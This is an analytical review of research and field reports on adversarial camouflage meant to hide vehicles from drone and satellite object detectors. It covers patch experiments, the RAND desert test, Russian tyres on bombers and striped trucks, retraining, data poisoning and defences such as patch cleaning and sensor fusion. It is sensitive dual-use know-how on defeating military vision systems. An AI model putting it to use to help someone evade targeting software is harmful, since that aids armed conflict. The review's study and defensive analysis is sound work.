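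The most extreme results still limit the fraction of frames in which the car could have been detected. At the attacker's best ratio, 0.197, the average score falls to about 0.18. No more than 35 percent of frames can reach 0.50, because a larger share would push the average above 0.18 even if all the other frames scored zero. The pattern therefore hides the car in at least 65 percent of frames. At 0.746, the ratio for the white car in the car park, the average is about 0.67. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 34 percent of frames must score above 0.50, and the true share is probably much higher.

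Even a high miss rate may not hide a vehicle that stays in view. At 25 frames a second, a detector that finds the vehicle in one frame out of five finds it five times a second. That could be enough for a program that links detections into a track, or for an operator who needs only one good look. The pattern would be more likely to hide the vehicle from a drone that passes over once and takes a few still pictures.

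Du and colleagues also measured the share of frames in which the score passed each of many thresholds. The results again differed considerably between the three cars. This measure is the more useful one for a commander, but it also doesn't show how many detections the other side needs before it acts.

### Newer detectors and larger patterns

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, but patches have also been tested on newer models. In *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection*, Xi, Ru and colleagues (2025) tested patches on cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs. Several of the researchers worked at China's Air Force Engineering University. They computed their patch against YOLOv5, then tried it on YOLOv3 and three sizes of YOLOv5. It succeeded in 84 to 89 percent of cases on sharp images, and in 66 to 72 percent after they added blur to imitate a fast-moving drone.

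They made the patch resist blur by concentrating its pattern in broad shapes. Under the heaviest blur they tried, it still succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for an ordinary adversarial patch. But all of these results come from edited photographs, despite the word "physical" in the title. The success rate also includes wrong labels as well as misses, so a van labeled a truck counts as a success even though the other side still knows a vehicle is there.

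Covering the whole vehicle gives the attacker much more surface to work with than a patch does. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a full-body pattern for a car, computed against YOLOv3 with extra weight on the angles and lighting where the pattern did worst. In a driving simulator, it cut YOLOv3's average precision from 53 to 2. It also reduced the scores of five other detectors that weren't used in the design to between 2 and 25, which is good evidence that a pattern can carry over to unfamiliar models.

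The pattern had far less effect on two larger models trained on broader collections of images. DINO's average precision fell from 90 to 74 and GLIP's from 94 to 67, but both still found most of the cars. If armies adopt models like these, success against YOLOv3 will be a poor guide to how well the camouflage works, although a cheap drone may not carry enough computing power to run them.

For the physical test, the researchers put printed stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi and photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres for a real car. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 91 to 28. That is a large effect, but *R-PGA* also shows that a pattern can work much less well on a physical model than in simulation. DTA, a rival pattern from 2022, reduced YOLOv3 to 37 percent of its normal precision in simulation, but only to 91 percent on the model car. *Physical Adversarial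 Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used 1:24 models for what it calls real-world tests. A model car is a fair check on printing and lighting, but it leaves out haze, dirt, a moving aircraft and most of the distance.

*VFACamou* (2026) did include outdoor tests with a drone, but the camouflage was for a person. The researchers printed a pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, filmed someone wearing them, and counted the frames in which the detector failed to find the person. They had designed the pattern to fool Faster R-CNN and also tested it on four other detectors, including YOLOv8, a much newer relative of YOLOv3. They report that it kept working as the wearer's pose, the viewing angle and the distance changed. This supports the claim that printed patterns can work when viewed from a flying drone and can fool a detector they were not designed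 for. It is weaker evidence for camouflage on aircraft, because the clothes covered most of the person, while the TNO patch was attractive because it covered so little.

### What the attacker had in advance

At best, these results show that an attacker who has a copy of the detector can greatly lower the score it gives a car when the camera looks down from a few tens of metres. Du and colleagues also had overhead photographs of the places where the cars would stand, and used 780 of the street and 500 of the car park to compute the patterns. An army could use its own drones to collect such pictures of its own airbase, but not of every road that a convoy might take.

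An attacker could realistically have access to the detector. Du and colleagues point out that the other side may use a publicly available model, or that an attacker may get hold of the system and reverse-engineer it. The unencrypted code that Ukrainian officials found in a Russian drone makes reverse-engineering plausible. The attacker would still have to recover the model, compute a pattern and repaint vehicles before the other side changed its software.

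The dependence on low altitude is a harder limitation to overcome. Shrestha and colleagues tested simulated roof decals at different heights against a segmentation model, which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decals succeeded in 69 percent of cases between 19 and 30 metres, 18 percent between 30 and 40 metres, and 4 percent between 50 and 63 metres. A longer lens would shift these heights upwards.

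The type of model mattered even more. Compared with a control patch of the same size, their decals gained up to 60 percentage points on one segmentation model but at most 2.6 points on any of four object detectors. The small gains on detectors are hard to reconcile with the large effects on YOLOv3, and printed patches also performed poorly in a test by RAND researchers. The detectors, patch sizes and cameras all differed, so these findings don't invalidate the side-street result, but they make it risky to assume that a pattern that hid a car there would hide a tank from a different detector.

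## The case that the threat is overstated

In an outdoor test that RAND researchers ran in California's Mojave Desert and published in 2022, their printed patches failed. Some other researchers doubt that a computed pattern works much better than an ordinary sheet of the same size. Others point out that a bright patch can reveal the vehicle underneath.

### A Jeep in the desert

The report by Zhang and colleagues and a technical paper that is harsher about the results both describe the test. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a property with cabins, trees, brush and loose dirt, where a drone filmed a Jeep as it drove around. The team recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with some shots as the drone climbed or descended. The main patches were sheets of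 matte paper four feet (1.2 metres) square. The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid them along its route.

The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was a ready-made model that detected almost nothing in overhead images, with or without a patch. The team had retrained the other three on satellite images, photographs taken from aircraft, and RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee. They had full knowledge of every model. The table gives mean average precision when they pasted the larger of two patch sizes into edited images.

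| Model's training images | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Aircraft | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Drone | 71 | 71 | 2 |

The patches had almost no effect outdoors. Zhang and colleagues write that they caused errors at about 100 feet, where a model might draw boxes around two parts of the Jeep instead of one box around all of it. Above that height the patches stopped working. Hartnett and colleagues could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The two accounts probably differ because the patches were designed to cause a different error from split boxes. Either way, the drone-mounted camera still revealed the Jeep's position.

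The team ruled out a simple printing fault. The satellite-trained model detected many objects that weren't there in close-up phone photographs of the printed patches, but none in a photograph of a white wall. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The team suspected that size was the problem. In an edited satellite image, shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect completely.

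### The wrong size and the wrong goal

The team's own figures show that the printed patch was much smaller, relative to the vehicle, than the one that worked in satellite images. Each pixel in those images covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a sheet 48 metres wide. The team printed the design about 40 times smaller. No flying height could correct the mismatch, because flying lower enlarges the patch and the Jeep together. By the time the patch filled 160 pixels, the Jeep would be more than 500 pixels long, whereas a car in the satellite images is about 15 pixels long.

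The usual remedy is to vary the patch's size at random while computing it. Hartnett and colleagues tried this on only one patch, varying it from half to double its original size, and saw no clear improvement. That range is far too narrow to make up for a factor of 40. Du and colleagues pasted their patch into each training image at roughly the size it would have in the real scene. Their roof sheet was slightly smaller than RAND's but worked from about 130 feet, so the 100-foot limit on RAND's patches does not apply to printed patches in general.

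RAND's patches were also poorly suited to hiding a vehicle. The program that computed them raised the detector's overall loss, which mostly produced false boxes. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that fixing such a patch to the Jeep makes little sense as concealment, because false boxes on the roof would still reveal the Jeep's position. They did it because it was convenient for filming the patch against many backgrounds.

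Even the digital attack succeeded partly by flooding the detector with false reports while it still found the Humvee. The drone-trained model's average precision fell from 71 to 2, but its average recall, the share of real objects a detector finds, fell only from 77 to 73 percent. The aircraft-trained model did miss nearly all the vehicles, with recall falling from 62 to 1 percent.

Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained each model for one to eight hours and used a single attack method. Their satellite-trained model scored 5 on a benchmark where the winning entry had scored 28, and it labelled the Jeep a truck or a building. They judged the outdoor results largely by looking at frames and published no detection rates for the videos. They argue, fairly, that a mediocre model is a realistic target because armies will often use lightly retrained public models in unfamiliar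 terrain, but this doesn't resolve the problem with the patch's size.

The test is still a useful warning to attackers. A unit that downloaded published code, computed a patch and printed it would probably make the same mistakes, and would not discover them until the enemy's drone was overhead.

### Ordinary concealment

Zhang and colleagues also argue that attackers often have cheaper, more practical and more effective options than adversarial patterns. A net or a shed hides a vehicle from human observers as well as software, and using one doesn't require a copy of the enemy's model. Hartnett and colleagues similarly argue that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over the sign instead of designing a sticker.

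The RAND team measured this only for speech. In their experiment, software identified who was speaking in recordings of Mandarin Chinese.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude methods beat the adversarial one. But the comparison is unfair even for speech, because the adversarial method was designed to fool software that transcribes words, not software that recognises voices. The team never compared a patch with a net, a tarpaulin or a dummy vehicle. Hartnett and colleagues say such a comparison still needs to be done.

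The argument is convincing for a truck that can stay under trees, but weaker for a moving truck or for the large transport aircraft the TNO group had in mind. An army could also print a pattern on a net it was going to use anyway, so the pattern would only need to be worth the extra cost of computing and printing it.

### How much the attacker has to know

Zhang and colleagues list "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons these attacks are hard to carry out. Their own classifier experiment undercuts this, since the attack left accuracy at 8 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and 18 percent when the attacker had none. They accept that either result would be enough to disrupt an operation.

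One suggested reason the attack worked almost as well without knowledge of the target model is that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are very uniform, so an attacker's substitute model ends up much like the original. Military imagery varies more and is harder to obtain, which should make a good substitute model harder to build.

Attempts to protect the model also had drawbacks. The team considered keeping several models in reserve, so that a defender could replace one whose parameters had leaked, but each model would then have less training data. When they divided the data among three models, the black-box attack cut accuracy to between 10 and 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

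Evidence from more realistic models is mixed. The Norwegian frigate pattern failed against unfamiliar classifiers, while *R-PGA*'s car pattern carried over to most of the other detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches designed to carry over between models caused large drops in accuracy across seven detectors, but those patches hid people at ground level, where the camera is close. An attacker who doesn't know the model can succeed, but has no good way to tell beforehand whether a particular pattern will work.

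### What a patch does without the pattern

Shrestha and colleagues compared every computed decal with a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size on the same vehicles. They counted only vehicles that the detector had found in the unaltered picture. Net success is the share of these vehicles that the detector missed with the decal, minus the share it missed with the control.

One of the two decals tested used a standard set of colours, and the other used only colours that the printer could reproduce. The standard-colour decal did slightly better against detectors, and the table gives its results.

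| Detector | Lost with computed decal | Lost with control | Net success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.9 points |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6 points |

On three of the four detectors, the control accounts for more than half of the apparent success. With the printable colours, FCOS lost 5.3 percent of vehicles to the computed decal and 4.9 percent to the control, so the computed pattern added almost nothing. Even on RetinaNet, which the attack had full knowledge of, the gain over the control was only about two percentage points.

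If a team reports that its patch hid 6 percent of vehicles but didn't run such a control, a reader can't tell whether the pattern hid them or whether any sheet would have. Larger effects can also occur without an adversarial pattern. CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes a written description of what to look for, lost about a third of vehicles to the ordinary cargo marking alone.

However, the adversarial patches with the best results clearly beat random patches of the same size. These were the TNO group's small patch and the roof patch that Woo and Lee tested in side-street images. Those experiments used older YOLO detectors, and the patterns didn't have to meet most of the limits on colour and design that Shrestha and colleagues imposed.

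The decals may also have performed worse because they were computed for views from almost directly overhead but tested at angles of up to 70 degrees from vertical. That can't be the whole explanation, because on RetinaNet the decal and the control performed about equally at every angle. A bigger concern is that the 2,534 test images show only three vehicles, and nearly half show the same box truck. Different vehicles could change the figures considerably.

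### One pattern for every picture

Many papers on adversarial patches include pictures in which a vehicle vanishes from the model's output. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether such results depend on fitting the patch to one picture. Using the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and 24 overhead views of pickup trucks, they computed a separate patch for each view and compared these with universal patches, which have to work on every vehicle from every height.

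| Patch | Vehicles lost | Vehicle pixels erased outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 42% | 3.0% |
| Universal, any colours | 58% | 6.5% |
| Fitted to one view, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| Fitted to one view, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |

The last column is important because any opaque sheet hides what is underneath it. A patch fitted to one picture made the model miss up to half of the vehicle that was still visible. A universal patch, which has to work in every picture, had little effect beyond its own edges. Limiting the patch to printable colours also reduced the effect, but by much less.

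Shrestha and colleagues' universal patch erased only 3.3 percent of the vehicle pixels outside its edges, even when they tested it on the same images they had used to compute it. Unfamiliar vehicles therefore don't explain the poor result. A single pattern couldn't exploit the weaknesses of every view at once.

A patch fitted to one view isn't a usable attack, because the crew would have to know exactly what the camera would see before painting the vehicle. But real cases can fall between the two extremes. A bomber parked on a known apron, under a satellite that passes at predictable times, presents a narrow range of views. Du and colleagues' patterns were also intermediate, because they were computed from hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park. That may be one reason their results were so much stronger. A truck driving through unfamiliar country is much closer to the universal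 case.

### Printed decals on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal that used printable colours and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, indoors and on a driveway. A small model photographed from nearby fills as much of the picture as a full-size vehicle seen from further away, so they converted each distance into an equivalent height. In all 21 pairs where that height fell within the range of their simulation, RetinaNet found the vehicle both with and without the decal.

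The true success rate could be above zero even though all 21 attempts failed. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3 percent as the upper bound because that chance drops to 5 percent there. Their simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1 percent for views from almost overhead, and at that rate 21 straight failures would happen about 7 percent of the time. The photographs are therefore compatible with both the predicted success rate and a rate of zero.

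Even this bound may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position tend to give the same result. If only the seven positions count as independent attempts, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 35 percent.

The only success came at very close range, where the detector's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Shrestha and colleagues left it out of the calculation because the equivalent height was below the simulated range. They warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. They cite Woo and Lee as further evidence of a gap between digital and physical results, though Woo and Lee concluded that the patches did transfer.

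### Patches that give themselves away

Another objection is that even if a patch hides a vehicle from one detector, a second detector might find the patch. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* at IQT Labs, part of an American non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies. He pasted ten published patches, including some by the TNO group, into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. He randomised the patches' size and position, as he explains in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*.

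The detector found the patches almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. But it had trained on the same ten designs, so this shows only that known patches are easy to find.

In a larger experiment, Van Etten computed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The vehicle detector's average F1 score was 0.55 on unaltered images and 0.38 when the vehicles carried patches. The patch detector averaged 0.68. Van Etten concludes that the patches were on average 24 percent easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide (0.68 against 0.55 without patches). Bigger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to spot.

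The patch detector also worked on most of the designs that weren't in its training data. Its average F1 was about 0.75 for the ten patches it was trained on and 0.64 for the other 14.

The patch detector did much worse on two black-and-white patches, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12, probably because they looked so different from its training examples. One of them was also the best of all 24 at hiding vehicles, cutting the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25. An attacker needs only one such design, and Van Etten leaves open how large and varied a collection of patches a defender would need to anticipate it.

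All these tests used edited images. Some of the drop from 0.55 to 0.38 must come from covering the vehicles, but Van Etten gives no results for plain patches of equal size that would show how much. A patch detector is also less useful if the other side lays the same patches on empty ground, because a detected patch then no longer shows where a vehicle is.

### Where the two camps part

The disagreement over altitude is partly about which camera matters. Zhang and colleagues consider surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, looking at targets up to 250 kilometres away. They estimate that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle. They also advise the defender to train a model that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible size in the image, which leaves fewer pixels for any pattern.

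Du and colleagues filmed from 40 and 60 metres, which is closer to the range at which a small drone works. Even at short range, distance quickly weakens a patch's effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches against detectors of people and found that the detectors' average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to nine metres. A pattern that works only at close range may work too late against an attacking drone, which covers the last 30 metres in about a second at 100 kilometres an hour.

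Optimists treat an attacker's full access to the model as a sensible worst case. Sceptics reply that access isn't enough. The RAND team fully knew its detectors and still failed outdoors. Both positions are reasonable, since an attacker can know the model without knowing where the camera will be.

The two sides also count success differently. If a patch lowers a vehicle's detection score from 0.90 to 0.55, that is a 39 percent reduction by Du and colleagues' main measure. Shrestha and colleagues would count it as a failure because the score is still above their threshold of 0.50, though a system with a threshold of 0.60 would miss the vehicle. In Van Etten's terms, the patch may have made matters worse if it is easier to find than the vehicle.

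A better field test would settle much of this. It would film full-size vehicles from several heights with a computed pattern, a random pattern of the same size, and no pattern, then count the frames in which each of several detectors the designers had never used found the vehicle. Neither the RAND team nor Du and colleagues reported outdoor results for a printed random patch. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12 percent success rate from zero would take on the order of 100 pairs of photographs, about five times as many as they had.

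## How long a disguise lasts once the other side adapts

The experiments on both sides of that dispute tested patterns on detectors that stayed the same. In a war, one army can retrain its software once it learns of a disguise, and the other can then change the paint. A pattern that beats every current detector is worth much less if it stops working after a week. Russia has tried two such disguises in plain view since 2023, one on bombers and one on trucks.

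### Tyres on bombers

A satellite photograph from August 28, 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine, with tyres spread over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Later photographs showed Tu-160 bombers and Su-34 strike aircraft covered in the same way. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours the explanation that the tyres were meant to mislead missiles that compare the view ahead with stored images of a target. When the tyres appeared, Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG, missiles that use infrared cameras on their final approach. Ukraine had also attacked the base with long-range drones, and some observers took the tyres for improvised armour.

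In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told a public discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane from above. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some software, but not that they ever saved a bomber. The War Zone treated it as official confirmation of its theory, but in the remarks the site quotes, Moore was talking about vision models in general and did not mention missile seekers or give detection rates.

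Moore's main concern was speed. She wanted a soldier who noticed the tyres to be able to label new pictures at once and have the model retrained on them. If that takes six months, she said, the Russians can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. The six months was hypothetical, but a ground crew can replace tyres with tarpaulins faster than a slow procurement office can deliver new software.

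A missile that matches stored images may be easier to update, because its operators could load a recent picture of the bomber with the tyres on. But the picture would have to resemble what the missile's infrared camera will see, and the crew could move the tyres before the missile arrived.

Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2. These are harder to keep useful, since anyone who identifies one in a satellite image can record its coordinates and ignore it from then on.

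### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white markings. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns (roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes). The paint covered most outside surfaces, including the tyres.

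Ukraine was then using drones to attack Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of these drones was the Hornet, an American model that reportedly costs $6,000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it without further help.

The photographs show only that some trucks carried the paint. Its purpose has to be inferred, but the inference is fairly safe because Russian bloggers and Western experts gave the same explanation, and the stripes make a truck easier for people to see. It is much less clear whether the paint works.

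Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the striped paint makes trucks look unlike the detector's training data and may work better than many people realise. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that patterns missing from a drone's training data would "certainly" affect its detector. Both were reasoning from how detectors learn, and neither cited a test on a striped truck. De Cubber did not say how large the effect would be, and the paint hides a truck only if it lowers the detector's confidence score below the detection threshold.

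Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on June 3 that the stripes would not stop his units from burning the trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) gives no figures to support his claim. Kolesnyk had a motive to belittle a Russian countermeasure, and he spoke only days after the first photographs appeared. Doubt from the Russian side is more telling. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian blogger who thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms in attack drones.

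Kolesnyk and Humphreys could both be right. The paint may lower a detector's score while an operator watching the same video sees a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful mainly while a drone searches by itself, and only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. It would also help more if one operator supervised several Hornets and relied on the software to choose which video to watch.

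How well a disguise works also depends on the sensor. Ordinary paint does not hide a hot engine, and Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that stripes offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera.

Showing that the stripes have an effect would take something like a comparison of losses among striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and none of these accounts includes one. In July the Radionavigation Laboratory, where Humphreys works, described what the stripes were for and expected such tactics to become common, but reported no results. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting continuously but declined to give specifics.

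RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might mean the Russians were changing their designs in response. That seems doubtful, because Newdick's article of June 1 already showed both patterns, and Ukraine would hardly have had time to retrain its software against the zebra stripes by then. The two patterns may just be the work of different painters.

### What retraining repairs

Humphreys expects any single paint scheme to work only briefly, because the Ukrainians would retrain their detector on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians would then change the stripes, and the cycle would start again. Experts disagree about who benefits from this cycle.

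Zhang and colleagues argue that once an army has detected an adversarial attack, it is "often trivial" to update the model against that specific example. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the weaknesses behind such attacks often cannot be patched the way ordinary software flaws can. The two claims are compatible, and Lohn also co-wrote the RAND report.

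A programmer can stop an ordinary program from crashing on long file names by adding a length check, but a neural network has no equivalent line to correct. Retraining it on zebra-striped trucks helps it recognize those trucks but may not help with spotted ones. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, attributes the problem to training data being finite while an attacker can invent endless variations. It concludes that the weakness is inherent in current methods and "currently cannot be fixed". An army can therefore retrain its system against every disguise it knows about and still be fooled by a new one.

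Zhang and colleagues consider this a normal part of war. They compare it to the Second World War contest over radio and radar, in which both sides kept defeating each other's equipment and the side that was quicker to notice and replace a defeated device had the advantage. Lohn is more pessimistic about the defender's prospects, because attackers can generally move faster and retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack.

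Lohn's cost comparison applies better to attacks on digital images than to camouflage on trucks. To show how easy digital attacks are, he altered a photograph of a university building so that a classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The code was no more than 20 lines long and ran in about a second. A new camouflage pattern for a truck fleet may be just as quick to compute, but somebody has to find the trucks, take them off the road and paint them. The drones' operator can copy one retrained model to every drone that can run it.

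### RAND's radar reflectors

Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence for quick repair comes from a simulation with radar images. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in SAR scenes that other researchers had made by inserting real radar images of vehicles into larger landscapes. They then added the simulated echo of a one-foot-wide (30 cm) corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle.

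| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| Reflector on each vehicle | 32 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| Reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

The reflectors reduced the detector's performance by 25 points, and retraining recovered 24 of them. The control, with reflectors placed at random, showed that extra bright spots confused the detector only when they were on the vehicles. Zhang and colleagues add that a cluster of bright spots would attract attention anyway. Simple image processing can find such spots without AI, and the other side could then send a camera to inspect them.

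This supports the claim that a known disguise can be easy to train against. It doesn't test Lohn's claim, because the attack stayed the same after the model was retrained. The team did not test the retrained model with reflectors at the edge of the vehicles, a second reflector or reflectors of a different size. By trying many positions in a few images, they found that three reflectors did the most damage when placed close to a single vehicle, so an attacker had an obvious placement to try next. They also expected that a large enough reflector could hide a scene completely, leaving nothing in the radar image for retraining to recover.

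The defender's task was also easy in this simulation because the team knew exactly what the reflector's echo looked like and could add it to as many training images as it wanted. An army facing striped trucks has only a few photographs from Telegram. It can use software to paint stripes onto its existing pictures of trucks, which should reduce the need for thousands of new photographs. However, the imitation stripes may differ from real ones in dirt, gloss and shadow.

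Retraining a model without examples of the disguise probably helps much less than retraining with them. In the RAND team's experiment on everyday photographs, an attacker who lacked only the model's parameters did almost as much damage as one who knew everything. Replacing a model with a new one trained on the same data would leave the attacker in much the same position.

### Who is faster

How long a disguise lasts depends partly on how quickly the other side notices it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They call the time to detect the attack "highly variable" because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

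Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side repaints its trucks every 30 days. The other side takes 7 days to notice the new pattern, 4 to collect images and retrain its recognition model, and 1 to update its drones. The paint works for 12 days out of every 30. Halving the time for collecting images and retraining would reduce this only to 10 days, while an army that took a month to notice each pattern would update its drones only after the trucks had been repainted.

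An army has difficulty noticing that a disguise has fooled its software, because the software raises no alarm when it misses a truck. To find the misses, the army has to search footage that the software marked as empty, or compare the software's reports with soldiers' sightings and satellite images. Zebra stripes appeared on social media within days, which revealed the disguise. A muted pattern would take longer to discover, but Wise and Plested's least noticeable patches were poor at fooling a detector.

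The side using the disguise also has trouble knowing when it has stopped working. A driver whose truck survives a journey can't tell whether the paint fooled a drone or no drone came, so the Russians may keep using a pattern long after that point. They could partly avoid this problem by painting every truck differently from the start. Newdick points out that it's unclear how hard it would be to train a detector against unlimited variations.

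One answer to camouflage is to train the detector on so many random patterns that it learns to ignore paint and rely on the truck's shape. But the detector then loses a way to tell military vehicles from civilian ones on roads they share. RFE/RL names green paint and the letter Z, which Russian forces put on their vehicles, as obvious cues for a detector. De Cubber warned against training so broadly that a system meant for military buses also picks out school buses.

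Newdick notes that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. But training a detector closely on them risks false alarms. Marijan warned that such a system might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The Russians could also exploit it by painting stripes on wrecks.

Frequent updates also give an opponent some influence over what the model learns. Lohn describes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, sometimes without breaking into a computer. If Ukraine retrains on recent drone footage, Russia can arrange what the drones film. Lohn notes that freezing the model prevents this, but a frozen model also can't learn to recognize new paint schemes.

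### Removing the patch from the picture

A defence that worked on every patch would end the cycle of new patches and new defences. In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) proposed cleaning each image before it reaches the detector. They pasted pieces of ordinary texture over objects and trained a small neural network to restore what was underneath. In use, the network replaces a patch with an estimate of the part of the vehicle it hides. Its training includes no adversarial patches, so it doesn't need an update for each new patch design or detector.

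The first test measured the attack on seven detectors, using edited drone photographs of cars, vans, trucks and buses. Patches covering 20 percent of the box around a vehicle hid it in 84 percent of cases on average. Random patches of the same size hid it in 55 percent and plain grey ones in 53 percent, so much of the effect came from covering the vehicle. These controls did far better than the cargo markings in Shrestha, Mahima and Perera's test, probably partly because they covered so much of each vehicle.

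The cleaning step reduced the patches' success by about 30 percent on average and added only about 4 percent to the processing time. The protection is partial, because an 84 percent success rate would still be above 50 percent after cleaning, whether the 30 percent means percentage points or a proportion.

An attacker who captured a drone could copy the detector and the cleaning network, then compute a patch that works against both. Covering the whole vehicle in stripes is simpler, because the cleaning network rebuilds a hidden area from its surroundings and would have little clean surface to work from.

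Many defences have failed after an attacker made small changes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme aims to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to build defences against broad categories of attack.

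GARD also produced tools for checking whether defences work. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks and lets researchers vary the conditions, and APRICOT, a set of images of physical patches. Google researchers contributed a collection of deliberately broken defences for others to practise on. According to DARPA, researchers often believed a defence would work across a range of attacks, but then found that it failed against minor deviations. Pathak and colleagues' method avoids one common cause of such failures because it doesn't depend on known patches. However, a fair test would let the attacker design a patch using knowledge of the cleaning network.

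### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on radar. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensor fusion, or combining the results from different sensors. Lohn also expects robustness to come more from the whole system than from a better model. How much protection fusion gives depends on the rule for combining the results.

Suppose a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar each detect a real tank 80 percent of the time and each raise a false alarm at 5 percent of empty places. Camouflage cuts the camera's detection rate to 10 percent and does not affect the other two sensors. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

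| Sensors that must report a tank | Plain tank found | Camouflaged tank found | False alarms at empty places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 96% | 14% |
| At least two | 90% | 67% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 6% | 0.01% |

If the system acts on a detection from any one of its three sensors, the camouflage is almost useless, but the system raises false alarms at one in seven empty locations, and a decoy needs to fool only one sensor. Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but a tank crew can then hide by defeating the camera alone. Requiring two of the three to agree gives up some of the advantages of each rule.

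Real sensors don't fail independently. Zhang and colleagues examine a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

The car's software made matters worse by changing its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system should keep following an object even when its label changes. This would also help against a pattern that makes a detector switch between "truck" and "building" from one frame to the next.

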